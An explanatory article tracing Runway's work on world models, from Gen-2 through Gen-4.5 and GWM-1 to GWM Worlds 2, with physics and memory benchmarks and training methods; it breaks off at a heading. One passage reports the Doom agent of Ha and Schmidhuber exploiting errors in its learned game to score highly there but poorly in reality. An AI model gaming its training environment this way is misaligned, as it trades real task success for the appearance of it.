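# Runway's general world models: from video generation to simulation and robotics

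## December 2023: what Runway announced and what a world model is

Runway is a New York company, founded in 2018, that sells AI tools for making and editing video. On 11 December 2023, its co-founder and chief technology officer, Anastasis Germanidis, published *Introducing General World Models*, a short post that launched a long-term research effort to build AI systems that can simulate a wide range of real situations. Broadly, a world model is an AI system that represents an environment internally and predicts how it will change. Runway's products at the time performed the related but easier task of making short video clips on request.

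Runway's current model was Gen-2, which it unveiled in March 2023 and launched in June. Gen-2 turned a text description, a picture, or both into a clip of at most four seconds, according to The Decoder's *Text-to-Video is improving rapidly, here are some examples created with Runway Gen-2*. The customers were creative professionals. *Runway raises $141 million to continue building the future of creativity* (Valenzuela, 2023), which announced new funding from Google, NVIDIA and others that June, described the company's purpose as creative tools for artists. In *Scale, Speed and Stepping Stones* (Jennings, 2023), a September interview for Runway's website, Germanidis described his "north star" as a two-hour film that someone could build scene by scene. The post on world models came less than three months later.

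### How a diffusion model makes video

Gen-2 grew out of Gen-1, a model that restyled existing footage. *Structure and Content-Guided Video Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Esser, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Gen-1 works. Gen-1 is a diffusion model, which makes video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

In training, the developers take a real clip x₀ and spoil it with random noise ε:

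x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

The numbers α_t and σ_t set how much of the clip and how much noise the mixture contains at step t. The network receives the noisy clip and estimates the noise in it. After training at every noise level, it can run the process in reverse, starting from pure noise and removing a little of the estimated noise at a time, often in about fifty steps, until a clean clip is left. A text prompt or reference picture steers each step. To reduce computation, most systems do all this on a compressed version of the video and expand it into pixels at the end.

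When an image model generates each frame of a video separately, the video flickers because nothing ties one frame to the next. Esser and colleagues therefore added temporal layers, which pass information between frames, to an image model. World models depend a great deal on how far that information can travel and in which direction.

In bidirectional generation, the model produces all frames of a clip together, so early frames can depend on later ones. If a ball has to land in a basket in the last frame, the first frame can already allow for it. This helps quality, but nobody can watch or steer the clip until all of it is ready. *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a model needed 219 seconds to generate 128 frames. Faster chips would shorten the wait, but the model still couldn't finish a frame that depends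 on later ones before the user decides what happens in them.

Autoregressive generation produces video in order, with each new part depending only on what came before and on the latest input. The converted model that Yin and colleagues built produced its first frames after 1.3 seconds and then generated about 9.4 frames a second. Autoregressive generation is prone to drift because each frame builds on earlier frames that may already contain mistakes. If a table leg is slightly bent in one frame, the whole table can be badly distorted a minute later.

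Diffusion works with both ways of ordering frames. *FastFrames* (2026) describes a model that generates video one chunk at a time and uses diffusion within each chunk. Developers usually build such a model by converting a bidirectional one. *Accelerating Video Inverse Problem Solvers with Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2026) describes bidirectional generation as still the norm among open video models, and Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026) calls the company's own series of video releases "full-attention" models, another term for bidirectional.

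### What a world model adds

A video generator produces a clip from a text prompt by sampling from p(frames | text), the distribution of clips that fit the text. An interactive world model predicts one frame at a time, repeatedly sampling from p(next frame | past frames, action). The action can be a key press, a camera move, a turn of a steering wheel or a robot command. Action conditioning means giving the model this action as input so that the predicted frame shows its result.

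Suppose a cup stands on a table with its centre 5 cm from the edge. If a video generator is given the prompt "a hand pushing a cup towards the edge of a table", the cup may fall in one clip and the hand may stop short in another, and both clips fit the prompt. A world model might instead receive a picture of the cup and the command "push 2 cm". The next frames should show the centre 3 cm from the edge. A second push leaves it 1 cm away, and a third carries it past the edge, so the cup should tip and drop. If the third command is a 2 cm pull instead, the cup should return to 3 cm, and a video of it falling would be wrong however good it looked. The two runs are identical until the third command, so the difference in outcome must come from that command.

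The two kinds of system are less distinct than the formulas suggest. Gen-2 could start from a photograph of the cup, and a prompt can contain the word "push". The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also allows for a middle case, in which a model accepts a sequence of actions fixed in advance but no new ones once generation starts.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a world model. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the definition still ambiguous. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which predictions must be useful for tasks such as control, planning or testing, not just plausible as video. Gen-2 does not meet that definition, but it does meet the looser one in Runway's post, which requires an internal representation and a simulation of future events but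 leaves out actions.

### Two earlier world models, for a game and for driving

Runway's post links to two predecessors, and both of them did take actions as input.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs from monsters across a room. They first recorded the frames and actions from 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player was about to die, from the current numbers, the player's action and a running memory of the past. The second network could then replace the game, generating new situations in response to a stream of actions without running Doom.

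They then used only this substitute to train a tiny controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, to dodge. An evolutionary method tried many variants, favoured those that survived longest, and varied them again. In the real game, where it had never practised, the best controller survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 that count as solving the task.

Early attempts went less well because the agent exploited small errors in the learned game, a problem that has affected world models ever since. It found ways of moving that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish in mid-air. In its account of the episode, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent as optimising against "the quirks of a neural network". To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the learned game less predictable by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters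 each prediction. They trained controllers at five temperatures and scored each one in both games.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the learned game | Average steps survived in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest setting, the controller came close to the maximum of 2,100 steps in the learned game but did worse in the real Doom than random play, which averages 210. The controller that did best in the real game had a mediocre score in the learned one. Results varied widely from game to game, but not enough to explain a tenfold gap between learned and real scores. A high score inside a world model is weak evidence of real performance until someone tests the controller in the real environment.

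GAIA-1, from the British self-driving company Wayve, applied the idea to real driving footage. Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023) trained it on 4,700 hours of driving in London, about 420 million images. The system turns each frame into 576 tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192 visual codes, much as a language model turns a sentence into pieces of words. It also receives the car's speed and the curvature of its path at each moment, and can take text describing the scene. A large autoregressive transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the next image token from everything so far. A separate diffusion model renders the tokens as smooth video.

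Because the car's movements are an input to the model, Wayve could test what would happen if the car moved differently. Hu and colleagues made the car steer out of its lane while holding its speed, which the expert drivers in their data had not done. The view of the road shifted to match, and in one clip an oncoming car manoeuvred to avoid a crash. Hu and colleagues chose these examples, which show that the model can respond sensibly to unfamiliar steering but not how often it does.

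GAIA-1 did not run in real time. Hu and colleagues got steadier objects when they rendered a clip backwards, from its last frames to its first. This works for a finished clip but not for live use, where the next steering input has not happened yet.

### The post of 11 December 2023

Germanidis described earlier research as confined to toy worlds, such as video games, or to narrow contexts, such as driving. As a description of coverage this is fair. The Doom model knew one room and a player who could move left, move right or stay put. GAIA-1 knew roads and two driving controls. Neither could have done anything with a cup on a table. (The summary does skip some work: Hu and colleagues cite world models that researchers had already applied to real robots.)

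The narrowness was also useful because each system could learn what an action does from training data that paired actions with results. Wayve's cars logged their speed and path along with the video, and Ha and Schmidhuber recorded every action of their random player. Film footage and holiday videos have no such log. Gen-2 had broad coverage of what the world looks like but no way to act in it. A general world model would need Gen-2's breadth and GAIA-1's controls, and the post does not explain how Runway meant to get both.

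The announcement does give a reason to start from video generation. Germanidis wrote that Gen-2 is one of the "very early and limited forms of general world models", because it had to develop some understanding of physics and motion to make realistic short videos. He had explained the reasoning to Jennings in September. He said language models became widely useful by learning to predict the next token, which forces them to build a detailed representation of the world, and he expected the same of models that learn to predict the next frame.

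The argument is attractive, but the analogy is loose. A bidirectional model generates all the frames of a clip together, so it never has to predict the next frame without information about later ones. A model can also produce four seconds of convincing motion by learning what cups, waves and walking people usually look like, without learning why they move as they do. Germanidis offered no test to distinguish these two kinds of learning, and whether video models learn physics was openly disputed over the following two years. He did acknowledge that Gen-2 still had trouble with complex camera and object movements, which is where a real grasp of motion ought to show.

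He then named the problems Runway would have to solve. A general world model must generate consistent maps of an environment. If the camera turns away from the table and back, the cup should be where the last push left it. Four-second clips seldom test this. Even the Doom model, which had only one room to simulate, could not keep the number of monsters constant.

The model must also let a user or an agent navigate and interact with that environment. This requirement changes the design the most, because the model has to accept actions as input and generate video in order, fast enough to respond to them. Runway's first system to meet that description, GWM-1, arrived exactly two years after the announcement. *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes it as an autoregressive model that generates video frame by frame and responds to actions.

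The last problem was modelling people. Germanidis wanted models to capture the dynamics of a world's inhabitants, including realistic human behaviour, as well as those of the world itself. A cup obeys the same few laws whoever pushes it, but a person across the table might catch it, shout, or not notice. A simulation has to produce a reaction that fits both that person and what the user has just done. GAIA-1's evasive driver is a small example.

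In the post, Germanidis reported no experiment, proposed no benchmark, and set no date. He did not mention robots, which would take up much of Runway's research by 2026. The post ends with an invitation to apply for a job. The Decoder covered the plan in the same article as two new features of Runway's video editor, and noted that Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, also held that AI needs a world model to make significant progress. Germanidis's forecast for 2024, *New Tools to Tell New Stories*, listed better video generation and more real-time interactivity but did not use the term "world model".

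## 2024 and 2025: do better video models learn physics?

Runway's short essay *Universal World Simulator* (December 2025) claims that video models do learn physics, given enough scale: "Video models trained at sufficient scale become world models." It argues, much as Germanidis did in 2023, that a model can't predict the next frame without learning how objects move, how forces spread and how actions cause effects.

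Suppose a cup falls off a table. It drops about 5 cm in the first tenth of a second, 20 cm in two tenths and 44 cm in three. A model that predicts a steady speed will misplace the cup by more in each frame, and training penalises the error. The model could memorise this one fall, but the training footage also contains falling keys, divers and snow, filmed from many heights and camera angles, and one rule for falling covers them all more compactly than millions of separate memories. More footage and larger networks should then favour the rule. The footage doesn't need labels, because each video contains the next frame that the model has to predict.

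On this basis, the essay, which reports no experiments, predicts interactive simulations "indistinguishable from the real world" in about five years, and within ten a simulation of physics and biology good enough to solve a significant share of today's scientific problems. It argues that language models will not achieve this because text only distils what people already know.

### From Sora to Gen-4.5

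OpenAI had made much the same claim 22 months earlier. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) introduced Sora, a diffusion model that could generate up to a minute of video, and called scaling such models a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. The evidence was a set of selected clips. Samples improved markedly as training compute grew, with the prompt and starting noise held fixed. Objects often persisted when hidden or out of frame, a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man left bite marks in a burger. OpenAI described these abilities as "purely phenomena of scale", since nobody had built notions of objects or three-dimensional space into the model. OpenAI also conceded that Sora got many basic interactions wrong, including shattering glass, and that food did not always change when someone ate it.

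Runway presented each of its next models as progress toward general world models. In June 2024, *Introducing Gen-3 Alpha* (Germanidis, 2024) called that model "a step towards building General World Models." Its clips include a tsunami in a Bulgarian alley and an ostrich in a 1980s kitchen, which are hard to check against any reference. Runway released Gen-4 on 31 March 2025. PetaPixel's *Runway's New AI Video Model Promises Character Consistency* (2025) quotes the company calling it "a significant milestone" in simulating real-world physics, but Runway's page for the model lists no physics benchmark.

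Runway (2025) launched Gen-4.5 on 1 December, claiming "unprecedented physical accuracy" and objects that move with realistic weight, momentum and force. The clips under that heading show a cactus person hugging a balloon person until it pops, a diver firing a machine gun on the seabed, and a parrot wobbling on a stack of a watermelon, a colander and a cactus. The number on the page is a rating of 1,247 Elo points, which put Gen-4.5 first in a public ranking of text-to-video models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Elo is a system from chess that turns many pairwise contests into one score, and here each contest is a viewer's choice between two clips. The Decoder listed Google's Veo 3 at 1,226 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro at 1,206. By the usual Elo formula, a 21-point lead over Veo 3 means viewers would choose Gen-4.5's clip about 53% of the time. The rating measures viewers' preferences,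 and a viewer can prefer a clip without checking whether objects in it fall at the right speed.

### The objections in principle

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) sets out the dispute over whether learning to predict video forces a model to learn physical rules, then tests it. One objection from critics of the scaling argument, which already applied to Gen-2, is that a model can reproduce familiar patterns of motion without learning the rule behind them. Such a model fails only when the scene is unusual.

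Another objection concerns cause and effect. A child who wonders why a cup fell can push it again, more gently. A video model can't intervene during training, so it has to separate causes from correlations using only the footage it is given. That footage includes many people pushing, pouring and dropping things, which weakens the objection. But a film shows only what happened after one push, and an interactive world model has to predict what would have happened after a different push from the same position.

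Predicting pixels also has a drawback. When wind shakes a tree, nobody can predict where each leaf will be, but a video generator still has to draw every leaf, so much of its training goes into detail that has no bearing on whether the tree will fall. Working on compressed video doesn't avoid this, because the compressed version must keep enough detail to restore the picture, including the leaves. A model that predicted only an abstract description of the scene could ignore them. The case for predicting pixels is mostly practical. Every existing video supplies them, nobody has to decide in advance which details matter, and developers with enough computing power may be able to tolerate the waste. Whether they can is an empirical question, as is whether models learn rules or patterns.

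### Physics-IQ: predicting filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, first released their test, Physics-IQ, in January 2025. They filmed 66 small experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. They ran each experiment twice and recorded it with three cameras, which gave 396 eight-second clips. A model receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of that segment if it takes a single image. It usually also receives a text description that does not reveal the outcome. It must then generate the next five seconds.

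Many of the scenes are deliberately odd. In one, a row of dominoes starts to topple with a rubber duck standing in the middle. In the real clip the duck stops the chain, but a model that has only learned what toppling dominoes look like will show the whole row falling.

The scoring compares movement in the generated clip with movement in the real one. The basic measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

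IoU = area where both clips show movement / area where either clip does

If each clip has movement in 100 pixels and 50 of them coincide, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. One version compares only where things moved, a second also compares when, and a third compares how much. A fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixels. Two real takes of the same experiment do not match perfectly, so the researchers divide each IoU by the IoU between the two real takes. A score of 100 therefore means that a generated clip matches a real take as closely as a second real take does.

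Runway's Gen-3 scored 22.8, third of eight systems. Google's VideoPoet came first with 29.5, and Sora came last with 10.0. Gen-3's IoU for location was 0.201, or 30% of the possible 0.678, the value for a real second take. When timing counted as well, it reached 0.115, or 21% of the possible 0.535. It often moved roughly the right part of the picture at the wrong moment. Gen-3 did well with red liquid pouring over a rubber duck and badly with a knife cutting a tangerine. When a burning match was supposed to enter water, it generated a photorealistic candle that appeared from nowhere and lit.

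To test whether models that produced more realistic video also did better at physics, the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can analyse video, pairs of real and generated clips and asked which was generated. It identified Gen-3's clips 74.8% of the time but Sora's only 55.6%, close to guessing. Sora was the most realistic system by this measure but had the lowest physics score. Across all eight systems, realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated (r = −0.46, p = 0.249).

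That result shows that a model can produce good-looking video and still predict badly. It doesn't show that visual quality and accurate prediction are unrelated in general, because eight systems are too few and Sora alone accounts for much of the negative slope. Sora scored low partly because it kept cutting to new shots when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and the measures treat a cut as a lot of misplaced movement. Still, people broadly agreed with the scores. In 25 comparisons with real footage, they found Gen-3's clip more physically plausible only twice, and for six of the eight systems they never preferred the generated clip.

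### Where scores stood in 2026

Newer models do better. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the record on the original Physics-IQ had risen to 62.6 by June 2026. The record-setting method steers a video generator with a second, "latent" world model, which predicts in a compressed space rather than in pixels. The result is progress for video models, but it also gives some support to critics of pure pixel prediction.

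Rädsch and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far anyone could trust the test. Of the 198 clips that serve as questions, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. They corrected both and ran six current models, none of them from Runway, on the old and new versions. Some of their results on the old version, with the old prompts, are directly comparable with those of 2025:

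| Model, given one image and the original prompt | Tested by | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | Motamed and colleagues | 10.0 |
| Runway Gen-3 | Motamed and colleagues | 22.8 |
| Sora 2, in October 2025 | Rädsch and colleagues | 42.8 |
| Sora 2, in April 2026 | Rädsch and colleagues | 12.7 |
| Grok Imagine Video | Rädsch and colleagues | 32.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | Rädsch and colleagues | 35.4 |

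Sora 2's score fell 30 points between its October and April rows, although the October figure comes from a single run. Better prompts alone then doubled the April score to 25.3, largely because the camera stopped drifting. A Physics-IQ score evidently depends on how well a model follows prompts and keeps the camera steady, as well as on physics, and a gap of a few points between two models means little. On the corrected benchmark, the six models scored between 25.3 and 34.8. A month later, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reported 40.4 for its developers' own open model, LingBot-Video.

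A different kind of test dispenses with reference footage and measures whether a clip obeys a law. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, published 40 such tasks in October. They look for relationships in which the unknown quantities cancel. A ball thrown at speed v and angle θ, for instance, reaches a height H and lands at a distance R:

H = v² sin²θ / 2g

R = 2v² sinθ cosθ / g

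H/R = tanθ / 4

At 45 degrees the ratio is exactly 1/4, regardless of speed, gravity or image scale, so software can track the ball and check the ratio in pixels. Each clip's score is 85% physics and 15% visual consistency, and a clip that is too inconsistent gets no points for physics. To test the measurements, the team ran them on simple animations built to obey the laws, which averaged 97.5 out of 100.

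Eight models made 1,280 clips. Seedance 2.5, from ByteDance, came first with 57.76, and the weakest model scored 18.81. Runway was not among them. The averages hide how uneven the results are:

| Task | What should happen | Best of eight | Worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vessels | Water settles at one level | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| Charged spheres | Like charges settle apart | 98.3 | 10.9 |
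| Floating ice melts | Water level stays the same | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Free fall | Distance grows with the square of time | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Equal-mass collision | Total momentum stays the same | 26.1 | 5.0 |
| Ice with a stone inside melts | Water level drops | 15.0 | 0.0 |

The scaling argument should hold best for free fall, since falling objects are common in video. But the models drew the ball convincingly and got its motion wrong. Every free-fall clip passed the consistency check, yet the average score was 26.61, including at least 12 points for consistency.

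The two ice tasks, which both depend on Archimedes' principle, are even more revealing. Floating ice displaces its own weight in water, so the water level doesn't change when it melts. If a stone is frozen into the ice, the floating ice displaces the stone's weight in water too. Once the ice melts and the stone sinks, the stone displaces only its own volume, so the level drops. Seedance scored 95.6 on the first task and 15.0 on the second, where its clips were perfectly consistent but scored zero for physics. A model that had learned the principle should do well on both tasks, so Seedance may have learned only that a glass of melting ice ends up about as full as it began. This is only a hint of pattern-matching, because it rests on one pair of scores from four clips each, and the stone task is harder to stage and measure.

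Human judgement is also an unreliable standard here. When Gao and colleagues had people rate the clips, two raters put a pair of clips in the same order only 56.6% of the time, and the automatic scores agreed with a rater 51.6% of the time. AI judges also make mistakes, especially about physics. Gao and colleagues report that in *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in generated clips, but 64.6% of those about physics.

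*What-If World* (2026) comes closest to testing the objection about cause and effect. It gives a model one starting image and two contrasting prompts, much like the push and the pull on the cup, and checks whether the two videos differ as they should. HunyuanVideo-1.5, an open model, passed 64.4% of the physics checks on single videos but 12.2% when both videos of a pair had to be right. All nine models tested did worse on pairs. Commercial models averaged 43.1% overall and open ones 27.8%. Most of these systems can show a plausible consequence of an action, but far fewer can show how the consequence changes with the action, which is what a world model is mainly useful for.

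There is less outside evidence on Runway's own models. *PhysRAG* (2026) lists Gen-3 at 0.51 on PhyGenBench, which judges clips made from prompts about physical laws, just ahead of its commercial rivals Kling (0.49) and Pika (0.44). In *BRITE* (2026), Gen-4.5 led five models, scoring 0.84 to Sora 2's 0.77. BRITE tests how well a model shows implausible scenes on request, so a high score means that Gen-4.5 follows instructions even when they conflict with patterns in its training footage. That is valuable for a film-maker and perhaps for a simulator, but the score does not measure physical accuracy. How well Gen-4.5 would depict falling balls or melting ice can only be guessed from rivals of similar quality, whose results are mixed.

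### The failures Runway listed for Gen-4.5

The most direct evidence about Gen-4.5 is on its launch page, where Runway praised the model's physics but also listed three weaknesses that it described as common to video models.

The first is causal reasoning. Effects sometimes come before their causes, as when a door opens before anyone presses the handle. Runway does not explain why, but bidirectional generation likely contributes, since nothing in that design requires the hand to move first.

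Objects also vanish or appear without reason. Runway's example is a cup that disappears after something passes in front of it. OpenAI had reported the same kind of error in Sora almost two years earlier, so scaling had reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

The last weakness is what Runway calls success bias. Actions succeed too often, so a badly aimed kick still scores. People probably film and share more goals than misses, and a viewer who asked for a footballer taking a shot may well prefer the clip where the ball goes in. A ranking based on viewers' preferences would not penalise this error and might reward it. The error is serious in a simulator, because a user comparing a good kick with a bad one needs the bad one to miss.

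Runway itself wrote that these limitations matter particularly for its work on world models, which have to represent the outcomes of actions accurately, and that it was researching ways to address them. Ten days later it released GWM-1, built on the Gen-4.5 architecture, according to The Decoder's *Runway unveils first "General World Model" alongside major Gen-4.5 upgrades*.

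## December 2025 to autumn 2026: GWM-1 and worlds generated in real time

Runway announced GWM-1, a family of three autoregressive models, on 11 December 2025. GWM Worlds generates places that a user can move through by controlling the camera, GWM Avatars generates talking characters in response to speech, and GWM Robotics predicts what a robot's cameras will show after a given command. Runway made each model by post-training Gen-4.5 for its own task.

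*Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the output as 1280 by 720 pixels at 24 frames per second, for up to two minutes. It also says Runway had not disclosed details such as the models' size, training data and methods, or performance figures. The launch page makes strong claims about quality but supports them with clips that Runway chose.

### How general is GWM-1?

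Runway called GWM-1 its first "general world model family". All three models inherit Gen-4.5's broad coverage of what the world looks like, which the Doom and driving models lacked. Their controls are narrower. For example, a model trained to animate a face from speech has not learned to steer a drone over a mountain. Runway acknowledged that the models were separate and wrote that it was working to combine many domains and kinds of action in one model. That is hard partly because the inputs differ so much. A camera move is a shift and a rotation, speech is a sound wave, and the meaning of a robot command depends on the robot's joints.

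The closest rival was Google's Genie 3. *Genie 3* (Ball and Spencer, 2025) describes the model as the first broadly trained world model to allow real-time interaction at 720p and 24 frames per second, with minutes of consistency. GWM Worlds roughly matched those figures. The GWM-1 family accepts more kinds of input, but Genie 3 covers its wide range of environments with a single model and lets users change the world with text prompts while they explore. Which system is more general depends on whether GWM-1 is judged as a family or model by model.

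Runway also presented world models as a route to much more capable AI. It argued that progress in robotics, disease and science needs systems that learn from their own mistakes, and that simulation can make this trial and error much faster. This works only if what a system learns in simulation also holds outside it, which was not always the case in the Doom experiment.

### Why a place changes when the camera returns

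In GWM Worlds, the user supplies a picture of a scene and moves through it while the model generates the view. Runway promised that the world would stay coherent, so that if you turn around, "what was behind you is still there."

A conventional video game stores the position of every object, so it can easily draw the cup on the table whenever the camera points that way. GWM Worlds, as far as Runway has described it, doesn't store these positions and generates each frame from earlier frames and the user's input. Its main record of the cup is therefore the frames that show it. If the camera turns away for 30 seconds, the last of those frames is 720 frames old when the camera turns back. The model has to find that frame among all those it has generated since, work out where the cup should appear from the new angle, and draw it there.

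Keeping every frame available slows generation, because the network has more stored material to process for each new frame. In a post about its Characters system, Runway (2026) described discarding or compressing old entries to maintain speed. If the entries showing the cup were discarded, the model will fill the gap with something plausible, which may be an empty table. Steering errors add to the problem, because if a commanded turn of 90 degrees comes out as 85, the user won't return to quite the same view.

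World Labs, a rival company, used a different design for its model RTFM, which stores each frame with the position of the camera. To draw a new view, RTFM retrieves frames from nearby positions, so it doesn't have to search an ever-growing history. World Labs described dynamic worlds as future work. They would complicate this design because stored frames can become outdated. If someone pushes a cup across a table, for example, earlier frames still show the cup in its old position.

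Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, measured how well 12 interactive world models preserve a place. Each model follows a path and then reverses it. Software rebuilds the scene from each half of the video as a cloud of points in three dimensions and lines up the two clouds. The first part of the score is

retention = min(1, s / d)

where d is the average distance from a point in the first cloud to the nearest point in the second, and s is the same distance between two random halves of the first cloud. Dividing by s allows for the fact that even a perfect return would not put the points in exactly the same spots. If s is 2 cm and d is 4 cm, retention is 0.5. The second part makes the comparison in the other direction, to catch things that appear only on the way back, and the memory score is the harmonic mean of the two. These are the results for the four systems with the best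 overall scores on short runs:

| Model | Memory score, up to 15 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 73.7 | 69.5 | 53.9 |
| Happy Oyster | 67.1 | 62.7 | 41.3 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 77.2 | 67.6 | 38.1 |

Genie 3 had the best first-person memory of all 12 models, but it lost almost a quarter of its score within a minute. HY-World 1.5 was nearly as good on short runs but lost half its score. Models that followed commands accurately did not always have a good memory. LingBot-World, an open model, scored 90.8 for following commands and 43.9 for memory.

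A world model can also respond convincingly to a command but get the physics wrong. *WMEval* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) gave the same actions to world models and to scenes in Unity, a game engine that calculates how objects move. In one scene, a rolling object hits a row of dominoes and sets off a cascade. An AI judge found the full chain of events in only 3 of 15 videos from Google's Project Genie, significantly fewer than in the Unity versions.

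Neither benchmark includes a Runway model, and neither does *Hy-Nomas* (2026), which also tests memory and compares its developers' own system with Genie 3 and two others. There appears to be no independent test of GWM Worlds or its successor, so the only evidence for the claim of spatial consistency is Runway's own clips. The results for rival models are a reason to doubt that this consistency lasts long.

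### GWM Worlds 2 and the WorldPrompt

Runway showed GWM Worlds 2 on 3 September 2026 as a research preview. The new model generates sound along with the video, and users can control the people and objects in a scene as well as the camera. Sessions have no preset length.

Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) divides a world into things that persist and things that change, and its input format, WorldPrompt, has a layer for each. The persistent layer contains a first frame and a text that describes the scene, the subjects who can act in it, and the "laws", which cover anything from gravity to a character's abilities and the camera's viewpoint. The other layer is a stream of events, each written as free text with a start time, an end time and a target, either one of the subjects or the scene. Camera movement is a separate input, given as a shift and a rotation for every frame.

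One of Runway's examples is a 20-second conversation on a rainy street:

| Part of the WorldPrompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Scene | A wet pavement beside brick buildings, with yellow autumn leaves on the ground |
| First subject | A street sweeper in an orange vest, with a broom and a dustpan |
| Second subject | A woman with a dark ponytail and a green trench coat |
| Laws | Gravity works as on Earth, so the leaves lie flat; the camera follows the woman |
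| Sweeper's events | Sweeps leaves, points forward, sweeps again; tells her to head straight down |
| Woman's events | Says "Excuse me", thanks him, moves forward |

Events can overlap, so the sweeper can point and speak at the same time. The example comes from the dataset Runway used to fine-tune its audio and video generator. From clips like this, the model can learn that "points forward" applies to the sweeper and not the woman, and that the gesture should begin and end at the stated times.

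The format helps with a problem that Runway faced in 2023, when most footage came without any record of the actions in it. With WorldPrompt, a person or a program can add that record afterwards by describing who did what, and when. But a description such as "pushes the cup towards the edge" doesn't specify a distance, and Runway hasn't published a test of whether "pushes the cup 2 cm" would produce a 2 cm push. The laws are also written as text. A line about gravity steers the model towards videos in which things fall, but it doesn't calculate the fall, and rival video models have often got free fall wrong.

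In live use, the events arrive during the session, and users can assign frequent ones to keys. In one demonstration, a player crosses a desert as a survivor with a spear while a second user, the director, turns the sunset into a starry night. Software agents can also take the controls. Runway told an agent to move a robot to a red flag, to a blue flag, and then to one after the other, and reports that it succeeded each time on the first try. This shows that the agent could steer, but with two flags and four directions of movement, it is a very easy test of a training environment.

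Runway lists several limitations of GWM Worlds 2. Fast camera turns can degrade textures and shapes, and long-term memory is imperfect. Some uses also need a separate program to track the state of the world and supply events, for instance to write a character's replies to a player. In those cases, GWM Worlds 2 provides the pictures and sound, while other software does part of the simulation.

### From a slow model to a live one

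After fine-tuning, the model could follow a WorldPrompt, but it was still bidirectional and too slow to play. Runway then trained it further to make it autoregressive. A week later, *Towards Instant Video Generation* set out the company's general method. *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence for Runway's interface model.

In the first stage, Runway makes the model causal by preventing the network from using later frames and training it to predict each frame of a real clip from the real frames before it. The causal model still needs many noise-removal steps per frame. Generating 24 frames per second leaves about 42 milliseconds for each frame, so fifty steps would get less than one millisecond each.

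Distillation reduces the work to a few steps by training a fast "student" model to match a slower "teacher", here a bidirectional model that stays fixed during training. Runway uses a variant called distribution matching distillation. The student makes a clip in a few steps, and the training program adds noise to it. The teacher then estimates the clean clip based on what good video looks like, while a third network, the critic, estimates it based on what the student has been producing. The difference between the two estimates shows how the student's output differs from good video, and training moves the student toward the teacher.

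During the first round of distillation, the student still gets real frames as context. In live use it gets its own frames, which contain small mistakes that it never met in training. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let e_t be the error in frame t. Each new frame adds a fresh error b and inherits the previous error multiplied by a:

e_(t+1) = a e_t + b

If b is 1 and a is 1.05, the error after 100 frames is about 2,600. If a is 0.95, it levels off at 20. Halving b, the error each new frame adds, would still leave a total of about 1,300 in the first case, so how the model handles errors from earlier frames matters far more than how much error each new frame adds.

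Runway's second round of distillation in effect tries to bring a below 1. The student generates whole sequences during training, using each frame as context for the next, and the teacher guides the result. If a slightly bent table leg becomes a distorted table fifty frames later, training penalises the distortion, which pushes the student towards straightening the leg. Runway reports that most of the improvement came from this round, though it gives no measurements. It also found that training should begin with short sequences and gradually lengthen them, because early in training the student drifts so far by the end of a long sequence that the teacher's guidance no longer relates to what is on screen.

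This training keeps the video's image quality from degrading, but it does not extend the model's memory, so a cup can disappear from a table even while the picture stays clean.

Other groups use similar methods. By June 2025, Huang, Li and colleagues had trained a video model on its own output and run it in real time on a single consumer graphics card (*Self Forcing: Bridging the Train-Test Gap in Autoregressive Video Diffusion*). *SolarWM*, an open project, combines much the same stages, trains on five-second clips and reports sessions lasting minutes to hours. If Runway has a technical lead, it more likely comes from its base models and training data than from the conversion.

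### Solaris and Runway Characters

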